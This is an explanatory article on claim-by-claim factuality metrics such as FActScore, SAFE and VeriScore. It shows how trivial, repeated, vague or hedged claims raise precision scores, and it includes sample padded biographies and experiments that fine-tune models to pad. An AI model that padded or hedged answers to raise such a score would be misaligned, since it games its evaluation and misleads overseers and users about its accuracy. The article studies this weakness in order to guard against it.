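# How trivial and repeated claims inflate claim-by-claim factuality scores, and how to prevent it

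## How a long answer is split into claims and scored

Long-form factuality metrics measure how much of a language model's long answer the evidence supports. A model-written biography may contain dozens of dates, places and achievements, and nobody can check thousands of such answers by hand. The usual automatic method starts with a language model that splits the answer into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A second step compares each claim with evidence from Wikipedia or a web search. The score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Researchers call this procedure decompose-then-verify, and *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes its best-known form. Developers now report such scores for new models, and some researchers train models on them. Every claim counts the same, however obvious or repetitive, so an answer can score higher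 without telling the reader anything more.

### Why the unit is a claim

Take Edda Renn, an invented marine biologist, and an equally invented encyclopedia entry about her that serves as the evidence. Suppose a model writes:

> Edda Renn was a marine biologist, born in Bergen in 1921. She trained in Copenhagen, discovered a cold-water coral, led an expedition to Svalbard and wrote *The Quiet Shelf*. She won the Lindqvist Medal, married Olav Strand and died in 1990.

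The answer contains ten distinct claims, and the entry supports six of them.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Renn was a marine biologist | supported |
| Renn was born in Bergen | supported |
| Renn was born in 1921 | supported |
| Renn trained in Copenhagen | not supported |
| Renn discovered a cold-water coral | supported |
| Renn led an expedition to Svalbard | not supported |
| Renn wrote *The Quiet Shelf* | supported |
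| Renn won the Lindqvist Medal | not supported |
| Renn married Olav Strand | supported |
| Renn died in 1990 | not supported |

A single verdict on the whole answer would have to be "wrong", the same as for an answer with ten errors in ten claims. Judging sentence by sentence hardly helps. Two of the three sentences mix supported and unsupported claims, so a strict rule fails both and gives no credit for the three correct claims in them.

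Min and colleagues found that sentences in ChatGPT biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They also show two answers with 66.7% and 10.0% of their claims supported, and an all-or-nothing rule would give both a zero. Some earlier work added a "partly supported" label for mixed sentences, but people disagree about where partial support begins. A claim with only one piece of information leaves less room for that disagreement.

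### FActScore step by step

The procedure starts with the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Some models decline to answer for obscure people, and simple rules detect and remove those refusals. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes how the published code handles the remaining answers. The code splits each answer into sentences and sends each sentence to InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, along with a few similar sentences that people have already split into claims. InstructGPT returns a list of claims.

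A single sentence can yield more claims than a reader would expect. In Min and colleagues' annotated data, one sentence saying that the singer Ylona Garcia appeared in three television shows is split into eight claims. These include that she has appeared in various shows, that she appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* stands for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party, and that *ASAP* is a TV show. Human annotators who reviewed InstructGPT's lists split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. The number of claims in an answer therefore depends partly on who or what splits it.

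For each claim, a retrieval model then searches the subject's Wikipedia page, cut into short passages, and returns the five that best match the subject's name and the claim. A second language model receives these passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and the code takes the first "True" or "False" in its output as the verdict. A stricter variant also hides the words of the claim piece by piece and estimates from the passages how probable each hidden piece is. It counts a claim as supported only if the claim passes this test and the language model's verdict is "True".

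A claim counts as "supported" if the chosen source backs it, whether or not it is true. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, all about little-known people, and found support for three of them elsewhere on the web.

With S for the number of supported claims in an answer and T for the number of all its claims, the score of one answer is its factual precision:

P = S / T

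For the Renn answer this is 6/10, or 0.60. A model's FActScore is the average of P over all the prompts it answered. Each answer counts equally in that average, whether it has ten claims or sixty, and each claim within an answer has a weight of 1/T.

The definition rests on three assumptions, which Min and colleagues state openly:

1. Whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate.
2. Every claim in the answer has the same importance.
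3. The pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap.

Biographies checked against Wikipedia satisfy the first assumption fairly well. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the model that wrote the answer. Most disagreements were over debatable claims, such as whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article describes him as one because of the metal detector, which he commercialised but did not invent.

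The second assumption is a convention that the data could not confirm. Renn's profession counts as much as her husband's name, and the formula doesn't account for whether a claim is new to the reader or relevant to the question, so padding can inflate the score.

The third assumption concerns only the source, so it does not guard against repetition in the answer. If two claims restate each other, each still adds one to T and, if supported, one to S.

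FActScore also measures only precision. A model that refuses hard questions, or that writes three safe sentences and stops, may score higher than one that attempts a full answer. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, accurate biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but leaves out how she regained it and became queen. They left measuring coverage to later work and recommended that anyone who reports a FActScore also report the share of refusals and the average number of claims per answer, neither of which requires extra computation.

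### What the 2023 study found

Before automating the procedure, Min and colleagues had people carry it out. They chose 183 people of varying nationality and fame from Wikidata, a public database, and asked three commercial systems available at the time for a biography of each. Paid annotators corrected the lists of claims and checked each claim against English Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per answer.

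| System | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Claims supported (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

These are historical figures, and current models do far better, but two patterns matter for interpreting any such score. Precision depended heavily on how well known the subject was. ChatGPT's fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Precision also fell over the course of an answer. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because answers open with facts that are common in training data, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors lead to later ones.

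The annotators also labeled claims "irrelevant" if they were unrelated to the prompt or elaborated on an earlier claim without support. PerplexityAI often copied search results about the wrong thing, and 14.8% of its claims got this label. The published percentages add up only if irrelevant claims are counted in T, which lowers the score. Dividing by the remaining claims instead would give PerplexityAI about 85% and InstructGPT about 49%. The automated version labels claims only as supported or not supported.

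For each system, the best automated variant produced an average score within two percentage points of the human result, but no single variant did so for all three systems. The strict variant built on a small Llama model was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Using ChatGPT as the judge gave better verdicts on individual claims but average scores that were too high, because most of its mistakes marked unsupported claims as supported.

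The choice of models matters even more when comparing scores from different set-ups. Lage and Ostermann rebuilt the pipeline with open models, using Olmo to split the claims and Gemma to check them, and ran it on the biographies that ten models had written for the original study. GPT-4's answers, which had scored 73.1 and 59.9 in the two original configurations, now scored 50.1. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99. So a FActScore can rank models that went through the same pipeline, but its absolute level means little unless the reader knows which models split and checked the claims.

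Min and colleagues' larger automated comparison also shows that models with similar precision scores can give very different numbers of supported claims. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open models of the same size, both scored around 40%. Alpaca averaged 17 claims per answer and Vicuna 46, so a reader got about seven supported claims from Alpaca and eighteen from Vicuna. Vicuna's answers also contained many more unsupported claims.

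### Web search and verifiable claims

Biographies suit this method unusually well. Two successors from 2024 extend it to other questions by changing the steps.

Wei and colleagues (2024) built SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged and adds two steps. A model rewrites each claim to make sense alone, replacing pronouns with names, and then decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. According to *FactBench* (2024), SAFE runs Google searches and gives verdicts only for relevant claims. Irrelevant claims therefore don't affect the score, whereas they lowered it in the 2023 human study.

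Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argued in *VERISCORE* against turning every statement into a claim. Outside biographies, answers contain advice, opinions, analogies and hypothetical cases, and a metric that extracts these as claims lowers a model's score because they can't be proved. SAFE also extracted claims like "3.2 is a number", and it split a single remark about Longwood House into four claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. Song and colleagues also found that SAFE's relevance check removed some claims that should have been checked.

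The VeriScore metric extracts only verifiable claims. Each must describe one event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extracting model processes one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after as context, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. It extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from stories written by GPT-4 and 2.31 from continuations of non-fiction books, roughly the difference one would hope for, since fiction contains few verifiable claims.

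Three human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. They were told to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to remove, and the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check to save money. The result shows that VeriScore's extractor does its intended job, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting score is better.

VeriScore turns each claim into a Google query, and a model reads up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it. Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one category, "unsupported", after people had checked 320 claims by hand. Of these, 55% were supported, about 42% were inconclusive and only 2.8% were contradicted. An unsupported claim is therefore usually one that the search results neither supported nor contradicted, so the category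 can include specialised claims that are true as well as invented ones.

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that this checking takes about 100 seconds and about 60 model and search calls for an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. To speed it up, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass. It runs 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, and the two methods' scores correlate at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for whole models. They built it partly to make such a metric fast enough to use as a reward in training.

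### Recall at K and F1@K

SAFE and VeriScore also try to repair FActScore's silence about coverage. Nobody has a complete list of what a good answer about Renn should contain, so the designers replaced the list with a number, K, the count of supported claims at which an answer has said enough:

R = S / K, capped at 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. With K set at 20, the Renn answer has a recall of 6/20, or 0.30, and an F1@20 of 0.40. When S is at most K, the formula reduces to 2S / (T + K), so a supported claim increases both the numerator and the denominator, while an unsupported claim increases only the denominator.

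Recall in this sense measures quantity, so any supported claim raises it. The biography of Mary I would lose points for being short, but could regain them by adding six more facts about her father, even if it still didn't explain how she became queen.

Papers calculate F1@K in different ways. Song and colleagues set K for each type of question to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is lower. Rajendhran and colleagues count all claims toward recall, supported or not, which would raise the Renn answer's score from 0.40 to about 0.55 with K at 20. *FactAlign* (2024) fixes K at 100 and, following SAFE, adds to every prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible. A reported F1@K means little without K and the recall formula, and the choice of K also affects padding.

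The printed formula for S in the VeriScore paper mistakenly divides by the number of claims. The text defines S as the number of supported claims, and only that definition lets a fully supported answer reach a precision of 1.

### Who uses these scores now

The 2024 metrics are still standard in research. In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* used VeriScore, running on GPT-5, as its main measure. In August, *ElementCheck* (2026) included both SAFE and VeriScore among the baselines for a new metric.

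OpenAI has published the most detailed example of any developer. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model, takes its questions from FActScore and from LongFact, a prompt set released with SAFE, but replaces the rest of the pipeline. One call to OpenAI's o3 model lists the factual claims in an answer, with instructions to include only relevant claims and to list a repeated claim once. Further calls, with web browsing, mark the claims in batches of ten as true, false or unsure. The card reports the result as an error rate, which equals one minus factual precision only if unsure claims count as errors or are excluded from the total.

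OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the card, shows that gpt-5-thinking made errors in 0.7% to 1.0% of its claims on the three sets of prompts when it could browse. Without browsing, the rates were 1.1% to 3.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. When precision is this close to 100%, small differences in what counts as a claim could matter as much as differences between models.

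For questions like those ChatGPT users ask, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports the average number of correct claims per answer alongside the share of claims that are incorrect, roughly as Min and colleagues had recommended. The error rate was 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, with 7.2 correct claims per answer, compared with 12.7% and 7.7 for o3. The newer model's lower error rate therefore did not come from adding many extra claims. People who checked the grader's verdicts agreed with 75% of them, though OpenAI judged on inspection that the grader was more often right about errors than they were.

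A claim-level error rate can also fall without much change in the reader's chance of meeting an error. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes OpenAI's card for that model, which reports that, on conversations where users had flagged errors, the model's individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct. Another newsletter writer, karozieminski, reports from the same card that the chance of any mistake in an answer fell by only 3%. Both attribute the gap to the larger number of claims in GPT-5.5's answers. This is plausible. If errors are independent, ten claims with a 5% error rate give a 40% chance of at least one error, and twelve claims with a 4% error rate still give 39%.

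OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses whole-answer measures in its section on hallucinations. It reports how often an answer to a user-flagged conversation contains any error, and how often the model repeats the error the user had flagged. Adding correct but useless claims cannot improve either number, but giving a very short answer can.

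## Why adding easy claims raises the score

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that pass the check, so adding more claims that pass can raise it without correcting any mistakes.

### The padding formula

Take an answer with T claims, S of them supported, so that P = S/T. Now add m claims, and let q be the share of these that the evidence supports. The longer answer has S + qm supported claims out of T + m. Because S equals PT, precision changes by

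(S + qm)/(T + m) − P = m(q − P)/(T + m)

The denominator is always positive, so the change in score has the same sign as q − P. Adding claims therefore raises the score exactly when the evidence supports a larger share of the new claims (q) than of the old ones (P). For example, an answer with a precision of 0.60 scores higher if 70% of the added claims are supported, even though the other 30% are new errors.

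If the additions are certain to pass, q is 1. Setting the new precision equal to a target P* and solving for m gives the number of claims needed:

m = T(P* − P)/(1 − P*)

The effect is easier to see in the unsupported share, 1 − P. Adding claims that are certain to be supported leaves the number of unsupported claims unchanged, so doubling the length of the claim list this way halves their share. If 4 of an answer's 10 claims are unsupported, the share is 40%. It falls to 20% at 20 claims, 10% at 40 and 5% at 80. A poor answer therefore needs a lot of padding to look nearly perfect. But if an answer starts at 2% unsupported, doubling its claims lowers the share to 1%, which looks like a large improvement on a chart of error rates.

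If the added claims are less certain to pass, it takes more of them to reach a given score. With q below 1, the denominator in the second formula becomes q − P*, and the score approaches q but never reaches it. Raising a ten-claim answer from 0.60 to 0.90 takes 30 claims that are certain to pass, or 60 that pass 95% of the time.

Padding raises the score most where precision is lowest, so the largest gains come on the subjects the model knows least about. Doubling the number of claims in each of ChatGPT's 2023 biographies by adding ones certain to be true would raise precision from 80% to 90% for the best-known people and from 16% to 58% for the most obscure.

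### Ten more claims about Edda Renn

Suppose a model leaves the Renn answer as it was, with 6 of 10 claims supported, and continues:

> Renn was a person. She had a name, she was alive for some years, and some people knew her. Her profession was marine biology. She worked as a marine biologist. Marine biology was her field. She was a biologist who studied the sea. Bergen is in Norway. Bergen has a harbour.

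This adds four trivial claims, four paraphrases of the true claim that Renn was a marine biologist, and two true but off-topic claims about Bergen. If the encyclopedia entry calls Bergen a Norwegian port, it supports all ten. Precision then rises to 16/20, or 0.80, although the medal, expedition, training and year of death are still wrong. Reaching 0.90 would take 30 added claims.

| Change to the original answer | Supported claims | Precision | Unsupported claims left |
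|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Correct two unsupported claims | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Add the ten claims above | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Delete the four unsupported claims | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Keep only "Renn was a marine biologist" | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the precision can't tell the corrected answer from the padded one.

### Equal weights and no view of the whole answer

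Each claim has a weight of 1/T, so "Renn was a person" counts as much as the claim that she discovered a coral. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how little a decisive claim matters under this rule. They collected model answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model make two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece falsified. One of their examples is a long answer that gives the number of planets in the solar system as nine but still scores high because most of its other claims are right.

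Falsifying the key information lowered FActScore by only about 5–7%, and removing it hardly changed the score. For questions with a single right answer, the original answers contained 22.4 claims on average, of which a language model labeled 4.3 as vital to the question and 10.4 as less important. If every claim has equal weight, one false claim in 22 lowers the score by about 4.5 points, so a drop of this size is roughly what we would expect when one or two claims turn false.

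Equal weights would inflate the score less if the procedure detected repetition, but it extracts claims one sentence at a time and combines the lists without comparing claims from different sentences. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a biography of Joe Biden that states ten times that he is a human, which yields ten supported claims and a perfect score.

Fixing one of these features does not fix the other. Removing duplicates may not shorten a list of trivial claims, since they can all be distinct, and weighting claims by importance still gives an important claim its high weight each time the answer repeats it.

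### Ways to inflate a score

Trivial claims require the least knowledge, since a model can write them about anyone named in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues wrote sample biographies made almost entirely of such claims. The one for the photographer Toyoko Tokiwa includes the claims that she has a name and has weight, and the one for the actor Song Kang includes the claim that he won't live forever.

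A model has to know at least one fact about the subject to inflate its score by repetition. One sample spends twenty sentences on the Indian nationality of the actress Kalki Koechlin, saying that she is an Indian citizen, that she hails from India and that her homeland is India. Repeated claims get the same verdict as the first, so repetition works best with the fact most likely to be correct. Paraphrasing can also change the claim. The Koechlin sample moves from citizenship to birth and descent, which need separate evidence.

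A claim that might fail will probably pass if it is worded more vaguely. "Trained in Copenhagen" can become "trained in Europe", and "won the Lindqvist Medal" can become "received recognition for her work". If all four unsupported claims in the Renn answer were reworded this way, and the entry supported the vaguer versions, the answer's precision would be 10/10 without the answer getting any longer.

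Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, put a number on what the reader loses. They estimate how far a claim narrows down the possible subjects:

I = 1 − log(number of things the claim fits) / log(number of things of that type)

Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has a value of 0.39 on this scale, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" exactly 0. Factual precision gives all three claims the same weight, 1/T.

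Unlike the other methods, vagueness can help the reader. Goren and colleagues propose it as a remedy for overconfidence, citing the 2023 demonstration in which Google's Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of an exoplanet. Dropping "very first" would have left a true and still useful sentence. In their experiments with five models, replacing doubtful claims with less specific ones gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than deleting them. Human and language-model judges generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals. But vagueness raises precision whether it reflects honest caution or evasion, and telling the two apart requires measuring how much information is left.

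A model that doesn't know which of several possibilities is true can also state them all. An answer claiming that a coin "lands heads and tails" splits into "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails". One of these must be right, so the self-contradictory answer gets 50%. (Jiang and colleagues' method, Core, gives it zero.) With k alternatives, one of them true, q is 1/k, so adding them all raises the score only if P is below 1/k. Listing alternatives can still score higher than a single wrong guess. If Renn had trained in Oslo, "trained in Copenhagen and Oslo" would raise the score from 6/10 to 7/11, or 0.64. Adding Kiel to the list would lower it to 7/12, or 0.58, which is below the original 0.6.

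Off-topic facts raise the score only if the evidence source supports them. FActScore checks claims against the subject's own Wikipedia page, which won't contain most facts about other things. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim is true, but it counts as unsupported because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it. This is unfair to an honest answer, but it also protects against this kind of padding. A checker that searches the whole web would count the claim as supported, so only a relevance check could exclude it. Zhao and colleagues left that check out of their own web-searching scorer because they had seen no completely irrelevant statements in model answers. Leaving it out is reasonable for ordinary answers but risky when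 a model is rewarded for padding.

### Genuine detail and saying less

Longer answers can score lower when they add detail rather than padding. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. If claims are spread evenly over the text and the long biographies contain the short ones, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words were supported. This puts q below P in the formula, so the added detail lowered precision.

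GPT-4o's precision probably fell in longer answers because the model ran out of facts it knew well. Precision dropped more when it kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. Early errors had little effect. When Zhao and colleagues falsified the first sentence of each biography and let the model continue, 91.2% of the later claims were supported, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. This counts against Min and colleagues' suggestion that early errors explain much of the decline within an answer. Since GPT-4o's precision fell as its answers got longer, a rise in precision with length is worth checking, at least in similar models.

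Saying less can also raise precision. Removing r claims, of which a share q are supported, from an answer with T claims and precision P changes precision by r(P − q)/(T − r), so precision rises when q is below P. GPT-4o's precision is four points higher when it writes 100 words instead of 500. Cutting unsupported claims also removes errors, so unlike padding it can help the reader. The claim count distinguishes the two, since padding raises it and saying less lowers it. F1@K penalizes short answers but still rewards padding.

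### The splitter sets the weights

Equal weight per claim means unequal weight per sentence. Consider a rearranged answer about Renn:

> Renn, a marine biologist born in Bergen in 1921, discovered a cold-water coral, wrote *The Quiet Shelf* and married Olav Strand. She won the Lindqvist Medal.

If a response contains one true sentence and one false sentence, scoring each sentence as a single claim gives a precision of 0.50. If a splitter instead extracts six claims from the true sentence and one from the false sentence, precision rises to 6/7, or 0.86.

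Sentences in ordinary text commonly differ in how many claims they contain. *Averaging Bias* (2026) applies FActScore's splitting prompt to about 10,000 sentences from two collections of summaries and reports averages of 4.7 and 5.0 claims per sentence, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.8. A sentence one standard deviation above the mean therefore has about twice the weight of a sentence one standard deviation below it.

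In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of splitter matters. They took the biographies Min and colleagues collected, 500 from each of twelve models, and varied only the splitting method. One method used the prompt from WiCE, a dataset for checking Wikipedia sentences against their sources. Their own method used examples based on Bertrand Russell's idea that complex facts are built from single properties and relations. A third extracted claims from a grammatical parse and had a language model turn them into fluent sentences.

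| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse attached | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| FActScore examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| Claims extracted from a parse | 33.2 | 24.1% |
| Russell-inspired examples | 43.5 | 33.0% |

Unlike the others, the parse-based method introduced mistakes of its own. From a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees, it produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and only 86% of its claims followed from the sentences they came from. These mistakes count against the model that wrote the biography. They also changed the ranking, moving GPT-4 from first under every other method to third under this one. Wanner and colleagues recommend removing claims that the original sentence doesn't support, which raised the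 average under FActScore's own prompt from 35.3% to 38.0%.

The averages for the other methods differ by little more than two points, although the number of claims more than doubles. In ordinary biographies, finer splitting seems to increase supported and unsupported claims by about the same proportion. The choice of method can affect the score for a single sentence far more. The Nash sentence states that he showed an early aptitude for mathematics and earned bachelor's and master's degrees from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University, in 1948. WiCE's prompt splits it into four claims. FActScore's prompt splits it into nine, many of which repeat an earlier claim with one more detail.

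Suppose only the year were wrong. WiCE's version attaches the year to each degree, so two of its four claims fail and the sentence scores 0.50. FActScore's version mentions the year in only one of its nine claims, so the sentence scores 0.89. If instead the year were right but Nash had never earned the master's degree, one claim in WiCE's version would fail, for a score of 0.75, while the five claims that mention the degree in FActScore's version would fail, for a score of 0.44.

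Splitters can also create trivial claims from text that wasn't padded. The examples in the Russell-inspired prompt break ordinary sentences into pieces such as "He has a career" and "She has work". Wanner and colleagues judge splitters by how many claims they produce that the original sentence supports, so pieces like these raise a splitter's score. Fine splitting helps locate an error within a sentence, but it also gives more weight to sentences with many safe details, which a model can learn to write.

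## Testing whether a metric can be inflated

The only quantity in the padding formula that must be measured by experiment is q, the share of added claims that the verifier accepts. The verifier may accept fewer than expected, because an encyclopedia page rarely states obvious facts, such as that its subject breathes. Jiang and colleagues devised two tests that show how real metrics respond to padding. Neither requires people to label claims as true or false, which is expensive and depends heavily on the instructions they receive. Instead, the tests use texts that are plainly worse than an ordinary answer, which a sound metric should not score higher than that answer.

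### The people in the test set

Jiang and colleagues built a larger version of the FActScore biography set, with 1,024 people instead of 183. They took names from two existing datasets, looked them up in Wikidata and kept only people linked to a single Wikipedia page, so that the verifier would not check claims against a namesake's page. They sorted the people into four levels of fame and four groups of continents and sampled evenly from the sixteen combinations. They used about 80% of the people for training, 10% for choosing settings and the remaining 112 for testing.

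The even sampling affects the results because padding raises scores most for obscure people. Testing only on celebrities would make the same metric look harder to inflate.

### Test 1: train a model to pad

The first test produces a model that pads whenever someone asks it for a biography.

1. Write two bad biographies for each of five people, one made of trivial claims and one that keeps repeating an easy fact.
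2. Put the five examples of one style into a prompt that asks for "tautological, trivially true and easily verifiable facts" about a person. Have a language model write five texts in that style for each person in the set, then do the same for the other style. Jiang and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters.
3. Fine-tune a model on these texts with the ordinary request for a biography as the prompt. Jiang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. One graphics processor was enough.
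4. Score the trained model's answers about the test people, and compare them with ordinary answers scored by the same metric against the same evidence.

The last condition matters because changing the evidence can affect a score as much as padding does. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about twenty points for methods that produce long answers.

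Prompting is sometimes enough to run the test without fine-tuning. When Jiang and colleagues asked for obvious, repeated facts about the footballer Adil Rami, the answer scored 100%, compared with 81.5% for an ordinary biography. They name GPT-3.5 as a model that can produce such answers when prompted. But fine-tuning makes it possible to run the test with GPT-2 as well, a 2019 model that follows instructions poorly and knows little. If GPT-2 scores well, its knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

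The table gives the precision of the resulting texts under metrics that don't protect against padding. The topics other than the biographies come from WildHallucinations, a collection of named entities with matching documents, and ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts.

| Topic and metric | Mistral, normal | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
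| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.2% | 35.4% |
| Biographies, FActScore with Russell-inspired splitting | 53.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 40.5% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% | 70.3% | 36.0% |
| Entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 72.7% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| Geography, VeriScore | 78.7% | 67.4% | 78.9% | – | – |
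| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% | 49.5% | 39.5% |

A text that consists only of padding has a precision of q, so the padded columns measure q and the "normal" column measures P for Mistral. Under FActScore and SAFE with their own splitters, Mistral's trivial texts score between 83% and 89% on every topic. The normal scores vary more. Normal biographies score 54.0%, so the trivial ones gain 29 points. Normal entertainment and geography texts score around 80%, and the trivial ones gain about 7 points. Normal medical answers score 83.4%, and trivial claims add only 0.2 points, although repetition still adds 3.9. Someone who tested only trivial padding on medical answers might conclude that it doesn't inflate SAFE scores, but under SAFE, trivial biographies score 23 points higher than normal ones.

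SAFE's relevance check did not prevent that advantage, probably because "Renn was a person" is about Renn and therefore looks relevant.

GPT-2's trivial biographies beat Mistral's ordinary ones by 28 points under FActScore, but GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned too little about its subjects to produce a correct fact to repeat. The table has no score for GPT-2's ordinary biographies, so we can't tell whether repetition raised or lowered its score. Repetitive text about geography scored much higher, at 80.7%, perhaps because a place's name often reveals one safe fact, such as that it is a lake.

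VeriScore is the exception in the table, since trivial padding lowered its score by 11 points. A likely reason is that it checks only verifiable claims, so it may filter out the emptiest statements and score only those specific enough to be wrong. Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they ran VeriScore only on geography.

Repetition neither helped nor hurt under VeriScore, as the formula predicts when q equals P. However, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that VeriScore credits supported claims even when they are repeated or irrelevant. For methods that produce long answers, filtering out the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, a second set of prompts.

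### Test 2: corrupt a biography, then pad it

Anyone who read a model's answers would notice if it wrote nothing but "she exists". The second test is closer to what a metric might be used to score in practice, a biography with real content, extra errors and some padding at the end.

1. Score an ordinary biography and list its supported claims.
2. For each supported claim, toss a coin. On heads, have a language model change the claim just enough to make it false.
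3. Have a language model merge the claims into a readable text.
4. Append sentences from the models trained in Test 1, and score the text again after every few sentences.
5. Record how many sentences the corrupted text needs to overtake the original.

The Renn answer has 6 supported claims out of 10, a score of 0.60. Falsifying three of the six lowers the score to 3 of 10, or 0.30. Adding eight claims that are certain to pass then raises it to 11 of 18, or 0.61, slightly above the original score, even though the answer now has seven errors instead of four.

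Jiang and colleagues ran the test on Mistral's biographies with FActScore. The last column below is the formula's prediction for trivial padding, using the q of 0.83 measured in Test 1.

| Version | Trivial padding | Repetitive padding | Formula, trivial padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% | 54.0% | – |
| Corrupted | 47.7% | 47.7% | – |
| Corrupted + 2 sentences | 50.4% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
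| Corrupted + 4 sentences | 52.4% | 52.0% | 52.4% |
| Corrupted + 6 sentences | 54.2% | 53.8% | 54.3% |
| Corrupted + 8 sentences | 55.8% | 55.3% | 56.0% |
| Corrupted + 10 sentences | 57.0% | 56.2% | 57.5% |

Six trivial sentences, or eight repetitive ones, were enough to put the corrupted biographies ahead. The prediction assumes that each padding sentence yields one claim and that the corrupted biography contains 26 claims. The figure of 26 is a guess chosen to fit the data, but it is close to the claim counts in the 2023 study. With these assumptions, the prediction is within about half a point of every measurement, so simple averaging is enough to explain the rise.

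In the entertainment domain, corruption lowered the score from 81.5% to 72.4%. Forty trivial sentences brought it back to 81.3%, and it took fifty to pass the original, at 82.2%. Entertainment needs more padding than biographies because q − P*, the denominator in the earlier formula for the number of added claims, is smaller. With P* now the original's score, the denominator is 0.83 − 0.54, or 0.29, for biographies and 0.887 − 0.815, or 0.07, for entertainment, so each point of precision takes about four times as much padding in entertainment. Anyone reading the answer would notice fifty empty sentences, but an automatic pipeline might process them without flagging them.

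The number of trivial sentences needed also depends on how much the corruption lowers precision, and the published figures are puzzling. If half the supported claims became false, precision should fall from 54% to about 27%. If the merged text contained only the claims that had passed, half of them now false, precision should be about 50%. The measured 47.7% is close to the second figure, but the entertainment score of 72.4% matches neither. Some edits may have left the claims true, or the verifier may have accepted false ones. Anyone repeating the test should check a sample of the altered claims by hand. If precision had fallen to 27%, the corrupted biographies would have needed about 25 trivial sentences, instead of six, to score higher than the originals.

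Edits can also change more than intended. When Wanner and colleagues had a language model remove the key information from answers to open-ended questions, the average number of claims fell by almost a third, from 29.0 to 20.0. The versions with a falsified piece of information averaged 29.1 claims, so they make a much better comparison. Counting claims before and after each edit helps detect when an edit has removed or added too much.

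### How far the results carry over

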